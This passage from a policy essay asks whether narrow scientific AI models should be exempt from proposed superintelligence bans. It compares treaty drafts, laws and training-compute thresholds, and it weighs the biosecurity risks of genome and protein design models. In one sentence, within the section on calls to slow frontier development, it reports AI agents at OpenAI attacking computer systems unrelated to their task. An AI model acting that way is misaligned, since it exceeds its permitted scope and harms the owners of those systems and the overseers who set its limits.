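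Another version of the treaty omits the permission that protects application-specific research. Its *Article VIII*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable or more efficient, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The accompanying *Article II* includes architectures, optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights) and data preparation among those methods. Scientific models use many of the same methods, so a biologist who found a faster optimizer for protein models could be doing restricted research. Both versions contain the same presumption about unauthorized training.

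### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

A different approach is to ask what a system can do. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a test with three parts. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He describes AGI as the combination of three properties:

- autonomy, or independence of action
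- generality, or breadth of scope and adaptability
- intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks

Aguirre sees the danger in AI whose intelligence, generality and autonomy all match or exceed those of the most capable people. AlphaFold is extremely competent, but it has almost no autonomy and works in one field. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on the road. Aguirre would encourage "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties.

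He defines a narrow system as one that developers deliberately train for a particular task or a small set of tasks, and that needs retraining before it can do a new one. An inspector could in principle check this by giving the system an unrelated task. A weather model cannot accept a question about contract law as input, while a general-purpose model will usually produce some answer.

Under Aguirre's proposal, developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been negligent. More limited systems would have safe harbours from that liability, and specialized ones would get oversight in proportion to their risk. Aguirre also proposes hard caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI, so he does not rely on the three-part test alone.

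The test classifies superhuman narrow systems well, which a test of performance alone would not. It is less helpful for systems between narrow and general, since all three properties are matters of degree. An institute that broadened its protein model in small steps would raise the model's generality and autonomy only a little each time. Someone would have to decide how much generality and autonomy is too much, and a rival government would have to measure them, which is harder than counting chips.

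*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the London-based campaign group ControlAI, proposes a twenty-year ban on superintelligence. Supporting bans would cover AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and "unbounded" AI, whose capabilities its developers cannot reliably describe in advance. The proposal would also limit how generally intelligent AI systems may become. It is stricter than Aguirre's because any one of its prohibitions would be enough to rule out a system, whereas Aguirre is concerned with three properties in combination.

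That difference matters for some scientific systems. AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind presented in 2022, is a narrow program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. It cannot hold a conversation or plan anything, so it is far from Aguirre's triple combination. But training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so one could argue that AlphaTensor is AI that improves AI. The ban on unbounded systems could also cover a genome model, because its developers can be confident that it will output DNA sequences but may be unable to predict what an organism with those sequences would do.

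Legislators have started to use similar ideas. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar give two definitions of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill from September 2026. One is AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules for it.

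The words "or tasks" leave some doubt about whether scientific foundation models count as narrow. Predicting a protein's shape is one task in one domain. A biology model that outperformed experts at forty kinds of analysis would still cover only one domain, but a court might well consider forty a broad range of tasks.

In addition to its criterion of breadth, the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. An entirely narrow biological design model could have the first of these. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. That may be hard to reconcile with the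 ban on precursors if a model that helps design a medicine can also help design a toxin.

### Existing laws

The laws that governments have passed mostly require documents, tests and reports. Their definitions can be less precise than a threat of sabotage would require, because a misclassified laboratory faces paperwork or a fine. But the definitions have been through negotiation and legal review, and companies have had to apply some of them.

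The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. A narrow model does not become general-purpose merely by being large. The Act considers training compute only after a model qualifies as general-purpose. If such a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities and may pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing for serious hazards and reporting incidents.

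"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025. They suggest treating a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indication, and models above the threshold still fall outside the definition if they do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models for transcribing speech, playing chess or video games, and modelling weather patterns or physical systems.

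The weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues' draft would presume to be an attempt at superintelligence, is therefore close to a typical narrow model under the European guidelines. Protein models should usually fall outside the definition for the same reason. The guidelines sensibly use output as a clue, since a model that cannot produce language cannot easily write code, give instructions or do AI research. But this clue would work less well for a scientific model with a chat interface, which produces language even if it only knows about crystals. The regulator would then have to decide the underlying question of how many distinct tasks the model does competently.

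The AI Act has a separate exclusion based on purpose, which covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act also generally excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. Neither exclusion depends on how narrow the model is. A university could train a very broad language model purely for research and be exempt. A narrow materials model could lose the exclusion if its developer sold it for quality control in factories.

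The exclusion for research works tolerably well in European law because a regulator can demand documents and the exclusion stops applying when the use changes. In a deterrence regime, it would be the easiest exemption to abuse, because the builders of a secret frontier project could truthfully say that they were doing research and had no product to sell.

American federal policy for a time subjected some narrow models to more scrutiny than general ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their training of powerful models. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" emphasized breadth. Such a model was trained on broad data, had tens of billions of parameters, was useful in a wide range of contexts, and posed a serious risk to security. Until officials set technical conditions, however, the order based reporting on the amount of computation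 used in training. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data and 10^26 for others.

The thousandfold difference came from the type of data. A weather model and a language model of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would both have been well below the reporting threshold, while a genome model of the same size would have been at twenty times its own threshold. The government was concerned that such models might help someone make a biological weapon, which does not require general intelligence. The word "primarily" would have needed interpretation, since a developer might have escaped the lower threshold by mixing enough English text with the genomes, while making the model more general.

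President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. It had required reports but banned nothing. It is still a useful precedent because it set a special rule for only one branch of scientific AI. A deterring state could similarly promise not to sabotage scientific models in general, but exclude biology models from that promise.

American state laws on frontier AI define the models they cover by both breadth and training computation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model only if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties, such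 as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A weather model could meet none of the conditions in this definition, and a genome model might meet only some. A developer may have trained the genome model on thousands of species, and biologists may adapt it to dozens of uses, but it is hard to argue that a model that outputs only DNA was designed for generality of output. The law requires a model to meet all the conditions, so clearly failing one is enough to exclude it. The computation threshold alone would exclude almost every scientific model.

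New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, did not distinguish narrow models from general ones. It covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train, so a climate model trained at that scale would have qualified. The governor signed the law that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's. Those amendments made generality part of the definition, as it is in California's law.

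### The call to slow frontier development

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies proposed limits themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wanted this because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

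Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. In November, Amodei followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, host outside evaluators, pace their frontier work, and obey speed limits meant to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement.

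The three steps and the five principles do not mention specialized models, and neither do the replies or the plans for an incident hotline and further cooperation that came out of the US-China talks in September. Most scientific institutes are left out because the steps concern frontier companies, but nothing guarantees them an exemption. It is also unclear what the omission means for Google DeepMind, which builds both frontier models and AlphaFold. Evaluators with an employee's access might also see its protein projects, and could perhaps confirm that the company had described them accurately.

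Of the five principles, the speed limit is closest to the red line that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. Both would leave weather and protein models alone without defining narrow AI.

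## How much computation do scientific models use?

Most scientific AI models are small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a February 2026 survey by a nonprofit that tracks AI development, covers 1,196 models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and universities built the large majority. If all scientific models were small, a limit on training computation would make an exemption almost unnecessary. Scientific models would fall below the limit and frontier projects above it, and nobody would have to define terms such as "weather model". But the largest training runs in biology took about 10^24 FLOP, which costs millions of dollars and is more than some capable language models needed.

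### The formula and a worked example

Developers seldom publish the number of operations in a training run, so most figures are estimates. The usual formula is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. It is accurate if the network uses each parameter exactly once per token and D counts a token every time it is used in training.

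Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, is a good example. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report that the largest version has 40.3 billion parameters and that they trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

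which is also the figure they list.

The result is slightly uncertain because Evo 2 is not a pure transformer. It combines convolutions, which slide a small set of weights along the DNA sequence, with attention, the operation by which a transformer compares each token with others. Attention takes more work per token in longer sequences, although the number of parameters stays the same, and Brixi and colleagues did not account for this. This omission probably matters little. They trained on 6.6 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024 letters and 1.1 trillion in sequences of 8,192, which leaves about 1.6 trillion for the last phase, in which they lengthened the sequences to as many as a million letters. If the tokens in that phase took twice as much computation as the formula assumes, the total would be 2.6 × 10^24. The run would fall below 10^24 only if the estimate were more than double the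 true figure.

### When the formula fails

Some large language models depart further from the formula because they use only a small share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the formula to the 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Applying it to all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

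Scientific networks more often have the opposite problem, because they use the same parameters many times. A convolutional network can apply one small set of weights at thousands of points on a weather map. A graph network, a common type in materials science, applies the same weights to every atom in a crystal and every pair of neighbouring atoms. Counting the whole map or crystal as a single token would give a figure that was far too low. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* therefore gives separate operation counts for each type of layer, which an analyst can add up across the network.

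Estimates of training compute can also be wrong when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. The same documentation gives the example of DNABERT, a 2021 model with 110 million parameters that was trained on the human genome. The genome has about three billion letters, but DNABERT trained for 120,000 steps, each with 2,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. That makes up to 123 billion tokens and 8 × 10^19 FLOP. Using the length of the genome as D would give an estimate forty times too low.

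A similar mix-up could decide whether a larger model is legal. Brixi and colleagues list ESM3, a protein model, with 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for those figures, but they list 1.07 × 10^24, and Biohub's announcement, *ESM3*, also puts the total above 10^24. The numbers would agree if ESM3 was trained on its data about 2.4 times over, so 771 billion may be the size of the dataset rather than the number of tokens processed. An inspector who used the lower FLOP estimate would conclude that the run complied with a ban at 10^24.

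A fourth complication is that many scientific models build on earlier ones. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey started from an existing model, most often from the ESM-2 family of protein models. The largest ESM-2 model took 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while adapting it to a new task may take a tiny fraction of that. According to its documentation, Epoch AI includes the computation used to train any pretrained model that developers use as a component. A law that did the same would treat a student's weekend project adapting that ESM-2 model as a large training run, but counting only the new training would let a developer split a large run into several small ones.

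When a network's design is unknown, an analyst can estimate its training computation from the hardware. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, which is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. DNABERT took 25 days to train on eight graphics chips. At 30 percent of peak speed, this comes to 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.7 times the result from counting operations. That is good agreement for this kind of work, since Epoch AI uses the label "confident" to mean a 90 percent chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate.

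The hardware method can also be used to estimate how long it would take to reach the thresholds. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40 percent of that speed, one chip would take about 290 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, and a thousand would reach 10^24 in a month. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep up to 16 H100s, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Those 16 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring begins, in less than three weeks, but would need about eleven years to train Evo 2.

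### Scientific models against the thresholds

The table below compares models with four thresholds: 10^22 for monitoring under the draft treaty, 10^23 for reporting biological models under President Biden's revoked order, 10^24 for the draft treaty's ban, and 10^26 for California's law. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's list of notable models.

Two of the entries are biological models from 2026. The company Basecamp Research trained EDEN on DNA from more than a million newly discovered species, in what appears to be the year's largest scientific training run with a published compute figure. The company reports using 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP on 1,008 Nvidia chips. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, which describes the method, reports up to 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a somewhat lower 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.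 Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about ten times higher than the company's figure for EDEN, although Basecamp Research calls that figure comparable to "GPT-4 class models". The other entry, ESMC, is a protein model whose computation is given in Biohub's documentation, *ESMC 6B*.

Epoch AI's list has no materials models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) names several, including MatterGen and MACE-MP-0, but does not give their training computation. The data available to such models still allows a rough estimate. Open Molecules 2025, one of the largest datasets in the field, holds over 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations on structures of up to 350 atoms. If each atom counts as a token, a model with a billion parameters would use only 2 × 10^20 FLOP to go through 100 million structures once, even if every structure had 350 atoms. If the network also applied its weights to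 30 neighbours of each atom, the total would be about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Two passes through the data would then exceed 10^22 FLOP, but reaching 10^24 would take about 160 passes.

| Model | Type | Training FLOP | Highest threshold passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 5.0 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General-purpose | 3.4 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Epoch AI |
| Evo 2 | Genomes | 2.25 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Brixi and colleagues |
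| EDEN | Genomes | 1.95 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Basecamp Research |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss-20b | General-purpose | 5.5 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Epoch AI |
| ESMC 6B | Proteins | 2.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Biohub |
| AlphaFold 3 | Molecular structures | 4.1 × 10^22 | 10^22 | Epoch AI |
| Pangu-Weather | Weather | 4.0 × 10^22 | 10^22 | Epoch AI |
| GraphCast | Weather | 2.1 × 10^22 | 10^22 | Epoch AI |
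| FGN | Weather | 9.6 × 10^21 | None | Epoch AI |
| Hypothetical materials model, one pass | Atoms | 0.2–6 × 10^21 | None | Calculation above |
| GenCast | Weather | 8.2 × 10^20 | None | Epoch AI |

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary. Developers of newer models may well have used more computation without publishing enough information to estimate it.

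No single computation threshold would separate the scientific models in this table from the general-purpose ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b can write code and answer questions on almost any subject, but it took half as much computation as ESM3 and a quarter as much as Evo 2. A limit low enough to stop gpt-oss-20b would also stop the three largest biological models. A limit just high enough to permit Evo 2 would let developers train new general-purpose models with four times the computation of gpt-oss-20b. Under the draft treaty's ban at 10^24, a laboratory could not train another Evo 2 without an exception, but a company could apply to train another gpt-oss-20b. Scher and colleagues would still restrict research on better general-purpose models, which is a sensible precaution given how much developers can already do below the ban.

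The weather models all used far less computation than the ban's limit, and Pangu-Weather, the largest of them, used a twenty-fifth of it. But Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AlphaFold 3 each used more than 10^22 operations, so the treaty coalition's authorities would have had to approve and monitor their training. FGN, a Google DeepMind model from 2025, is so close to 10^22 that whether it fell under the same rules could depend on how its operations were counted. The draft treaty counts each 32-bit operation as more than one 16-bit operation. If the treaty's technical body cut the ban's limit to a third each year to keep pace with better algorithms, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AlphaFold 3 would all exceed it within four years.

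California's law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is high enough to exclude scientific models. Training Evo 2 took 44 times less computation than that, and a developer could train it, EDEN and ESM3 without coming near the threshold. However, nearly every general-purpose model on Epoch AI's list, including GPT-4, also falls below it.

A small training run can also produce a program that helps AI research. Training AlphaTensor, the matrix-multiplication program, took 7.1 × 10^20 FLOP, less than any weather model in the table. A run of that size would need no approval under the draft treaty's computation limits.

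### How much science would a limit prevent?

Smaller models in biology sometimes outperform much larger ones. The *AI Index Report* notes that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion, and that a protein model with 111 million parameters beat the previous leaders on a standard benchmark. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) also reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. Biologists could do much of this work under a ban at 10^24, and some of it below the monitoring threshold.

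Developers of large models have also been using less computation. ESMC took less than a quarter of the computation that ESM3 did, and Biohub describes the structure predictor built on it as state of the art. Brixi and colleagues also trained a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took about 10^23 FLOP, well within the range that the draft treaty allows with approval. According to the notes to the released code, *Evo 2*, a later version with 20 billion parameters performs like the 40-billion-parameter version and runs twice as fast.

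However, small models outperform larger ones mostly at specific predictions, such as whether a mutation is harmful. Evo 2 and EDEN are meant to do many different tasks and to write new DNA, and for these purposes the evidence still somewhat favours scale. Brixi and colleagues found that the larger Evo 2 predicted DNA sequences better than the smaller one. The EDEN researchers found that a standard transformer used extra capacity increasingly well as they enlarged it. A ban at 10^24 would therefore probably block some of biology's most versatile models but leave most of its specialized ones unaffected.

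### Growth since 2017

Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, describe rapid growth in the computation used to train biology models from 2017 to 2021 and a notable slowdown afterwards. The first AlphaFold, published in January 2020, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. Less than a year later, AlphaFold 2 took thirty times as much. AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and took only about fourteen times as much as AlphaFold 2.

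Epoch AI has estimated how fast computation is growing, using the four largest models at each point in time. For protein language models, which learn from sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, computation has grown 3.7-fold a year since May 2021, with an uncertainty range of 2.0 to 6.0. For specialized models such as AlphaFold, it has grown 2.2-fold a year since May 2022, with a range of 1.1 to 7.4. These estimates rest on little data. If Epoch AI uses the ten largest models instead of four, the first rate falls to 2.7 and the second rises to 4.3, with ranges that include no growth. Computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that estimate is much firmer.

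Evo 2 set the known record for computation in biology in February 2025, and the record did not rise in 2026. EDEN, released in January 2026, used slightly less computation than Evo 2, and ESMC was much smaller. If the record had grown 3.7-fold a year after Evo 2, it would have reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026, or nearly 8 × 10^24 if it had doubled each year.

A more recent model, CodonFM-5B, is unlikely to change this. Nvidia and the Arc Institute presented it in December 2026 as a tool for analysing RNA and designing medicines, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达、谷歌，轮番祭出生物模型* (2026), a Chinese business news report. It has five billion parameters, up from one billion in an earlier version. To match the computation used to train Evo 2, it would have needed to process 75 trillion tokens, eight times as many as Evo 2 did. A pharmaceutical company could still have trained a larger model in private.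 Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows little about such work and has computation estimates for only a small share of the public models.

The computation used by weather models in Epoch AI's list grew steeply until 2023 but has not grown since. FourCastNet used 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP in 2022, and Pangu-Weather used more than a hundred times as much in 2023. The later GenCast and FGN each used less than either Pangu-Weather or GraphCast, which also dates from 2023.

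Epoch AI thinks that the supply and quality of data limit biological AI more than computation does. That would explain why the largest training runs have stopped growing, and more data could make them grow again. In October 2026 Biohub, the US Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and several technology companies announced $1.8 billion for open biological data and the means to produce and use it (Biohub, *Open data for predictive AI models of biology*, 2026). Training a model of the same size on ten times as much useful data would take ten times the computation, and training a larger one would take more. If growth resumed now at 3.7-fold a year, the largest biological training run would still not reach 10^26 FLOP for about three years.

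## How dangerous are biological design models in themselves?

Training computation and narrowness are both poor guides to whether a biological model is dangerous. Smith, Rose and colleagues define AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They warn that some of these tools could help people with several steps in developing a bioweapon. A blanket exemption for narrow scientific AI would cover these tools too, which is the strongest objection to it. How much weight that objection deserves depends partly on how dangerous the tools are and partly on whether a threat of sabotage would make anyone safer from them.

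### What the models can design

In March 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed what biological AI tools could contribute to a weapon. Its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, considers three harmful uses of increasing difficulty.

The easiest task is designing a toxin or another simple molecule. The committee found that existing tools could already do this, but that the harm would probably stay local. Making an existing pathogen more virulent is harder. Tools might be able to model a few features related to virulence, but they lacked good data and could not capture how the many parts of a pathogen interact. Designing a virus from scratch is the hardest. No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one. It also thought that this ability, if developed, would add more to the risk of an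 epidemic than any other.

Little evidence supported any of this, and the National Academies acknowledged a distinct lack of empirical studies. The committee therefore recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance which new datasets or abilities should prompt a fresh assessment. One suggested trigger is a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate.

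A result close to that trigger followed within months. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect only bacteria. They released a preprint in 2025 and published the work in *Science* in August 2026. Evo 2 had designed whole genomes before, but McCarty notes in *AI-Designed Phages* that nobody had built or tested them in a laboratory.

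The team used a natural phage, ΦX174, as a template. It has 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA, and biologists have studied it for decades. In these experiments, it infects a harmless strain of *E. coli*. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The team made nearly 300 of them, and 16, a little over 5 percent, were working viruses.

These phages differed from known ones. The genome of one was only about 93 percent similar to the closest natural genome, and some guidelines treat anything below 95 percent as a new species. A mixture of the designed phages also overcame two strains of *E. coli* that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural phages failed. Doctors might one day use such mixtures against infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but the same ability to overcome resistance would be alarming in a virus that infected people.

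The experiment was still a long way from a human pathogen. The genome was tiny, the team had a natural template, and it first had to adapt the models to that family of phages. Before the adaptation, standard software recognized only 34 to 38 percent of Evo 2's phage-like sequences as viral, compared with at least 89 percent of natural ones. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, praised the laboratory work but criticized the lack of explicit baselines for the models, so it is hard to know how many working phages a simpler method of varying the template would have produced.

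Strictly speaking, the committee's finding that no tool could design a virus from scratch still holds, because these phages had a template, but it is much less reassuring than it was in March 2025. Whether the experiment met the committee's trigger depends on the word "predictably". At a rate of one success in eighteen, any single attempt will probably fail, but a team that makes 300 attempts can count on some successes. King and colleagues therefore seem to have met the trigger for phages. The trigger calls for a risk assessment, not a ban, and *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, stresses that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

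The committee's doubts about modifying existing pathogens have held up better. In spring 2026, the experts the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) consulted for its scan of the field saw continued refinement but no fundamental shift. New evaluations found that biological foundation models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations and do poorly on cases that differ much from their training data.

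### Checks on DNA orders

A design is a string of letters that someone still has to turn into a physical molecule. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, which use software to compare orders with sequences known to be dangerous. This screening is less reliable for proteins that AI has redesigned, because the new version can have a rather different sequence but the same function.

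Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, measured this weakness. They used openly available design software to produce variants of proteins of concern, then ran the variants through the screening tools that DNA suppliers use. Thousands passed undetected. The team then developed and deployed patches with four synthesis companies, according to *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a similar check at the design stage.

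Wittmann and colleagues report that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original protein, but this result is only as reliable as the method used to predict which variants would work. The study also dealt with new versions of known proteins. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that recognizing entirely new harmful proteins, with no dangerous original for comparison, remained a significant challenge for the future.

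Order screening also does not cover laboratories that make their own DNA. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, argues in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that sellers of DNA-making equipment could add another layer of control by screening their customers too.

The repair is relevant to the case for an exemption because it did not require stopping anyone from training a protein model. Narrow AI had created a gap in a biosecurity measure, and researchers and companies mostly closed it with better software.

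### How many tools raise concern?

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience have tried to rate the field as a whole. Their Global Risk Index scores tools on their capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a related safety test. The researchers started with 1,131 tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to experiment planning, according to slides by Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe (*Global Risk Index*, 2026), though a later review puts the number at 1,107. They selected 57 state-of-the-art tools for detailed assessment.

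RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern. Some of these can predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated "Amber", which warranted case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29, about half, needed no immediate action.

Nearly a quarter of the assessed tools were rated Red, but the researchers had picked the most advanced ones, so the share among all biological tools is probably much lower. The 13 Red tools make up about 1 percent of the original list, although nobody examined the rest as closely. A rating is also a judgment of what a tool could contribute, and does not show that anyone has made something dangerous with it, or could.

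Much of biological AI is of little concern. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up, focuses on tools that contribute materially to design, engineering or experimental planning. It leaves aside many that only classify, interpret or check data. A rule that treated all biology models as suspect would therefore cover many harmless ones.

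The figures on access are more troubling than the ratings. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the review with the lower count, reports that eight of the 13 tools in the most worrying group (61.5 percent) were fully open source, and Zakaria points out that nobody can recall a tool after its release. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. They work in 76 countries, and the 57 leading tools come from 24 countries.

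### Leaving dangerous data out

The main safeguard within the models is to leave dangerous data out of their training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. A genome model learns from examples what a working sequence looks like, so it should be bad at writing a kind of virus it has never seen. King and colleagues report that the exclusion prevents Evo 2, as originally trained, from designing viruses that infect people.

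Further training can partly undo this safeguard. How easy that would be and how much ability it would restore are open questions, according to a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University quoted in Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. It is also unclear whether a model needs data on a particular virus at all. If it could extrapolate from other viral genomes, as another Scientific American article noted, the danger would be harder to guard against.

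Excluding data on human viruses also has a drawback, because people who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs would like models that cover these viruses. The National Academies recommend more research on infectious agents for this purpose. One way to reconcile safety with this research is to leave sensitive data out of models that anyone can download, and to let only vetted researchers use models that include it. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a framework for this kind of managed access, with risk levels for tools, tiers of access, and ways to verify that a user is legitimate.

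Inglesby and Hanke go further and think nobody should pursue AI-generated genomes for pathogens of humans, animals or plants, according to *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. They also argue that the ability to compose viral genomes already exists without adequate oversight.

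### Are skill and materials still the bottleneck?

Sceptics reply that designing a biological agent is easier than making one. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out that an AI-generated design has no practical value until someone synthesizes and evaluates it. The National Academies likewise called physical production a significant barrier, and found that AI tools do not necessarily lower it.

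Biology is another obstacle. *From prompts to genomes*, a 2026 paper on AI-driven sequence design, argues that the difficulty is now getting a sequence to work rather than producing a plausible one. A viral genome has to replicate, package itself and suit its host, and a sequence can look natural and still fail at one of these. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, says that as genomes get longer, the number of designs a team must build and screen rises much faster than the cost of the modelling.

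A rough calculation shows how steep that rise could be. Suppose that a designed phage works only if every one of its genes works, and that each gene does so independently with probability q. A success rate of 5.5 percent with 11 genes then implies

q^11 = 0.055, so q ≈ 0.77

With the same q, a phage with 100 genes would work only a few times in a trillion attempts, and no laboratory could screen that many. But if a better model raised q to 0.97, the larger phage would work about 5 percent of the time, nearly as often as the small one did. Genes are not independent, so the numbers are only an illustration. Still, the sceptics' bottleneck seems to depend partly on how accurate the models are, because a more accurate model leaves less for the laboratory to do.

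History gives the sceptics some support, because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the cult as a warning of what a group with limited expertise can do, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, used sarin, a chemical nerve agent.

People usually answer that AI will lower the need for skill too. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent evaluations in which language-model agents could choose and operate several biological tools, so a user might need less expertise to benefit from them. Automated laboratories might eventually take over some of the physical work, but *BioFirewall* describes the existing links between design platforms and such laboratories as typically mock or dry runs.

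For an exercise at the Munich Security Conference, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) imagined an extremist group using AI tools to engineer a new virus that kills 60 million people. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* calls this a plausible near-term risk that deeply concerns technical experts and counterterrorism professionals. Because the scenario is invented, it is evidence of what experts fear but only weak evidence of what the tools can do.

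On the evidence so far, the sceptics seem to be right about the present, at least for small groups without much training. Their case is weaker for the next few years. Allison Berke, who works on RAND's new observatory for these tools, told Scientific American that researchers do not have a good sense of how fast the ability to design viruses is progressing. A permanent exemption would rely on that progress being slow.

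### Terrorists and rival states

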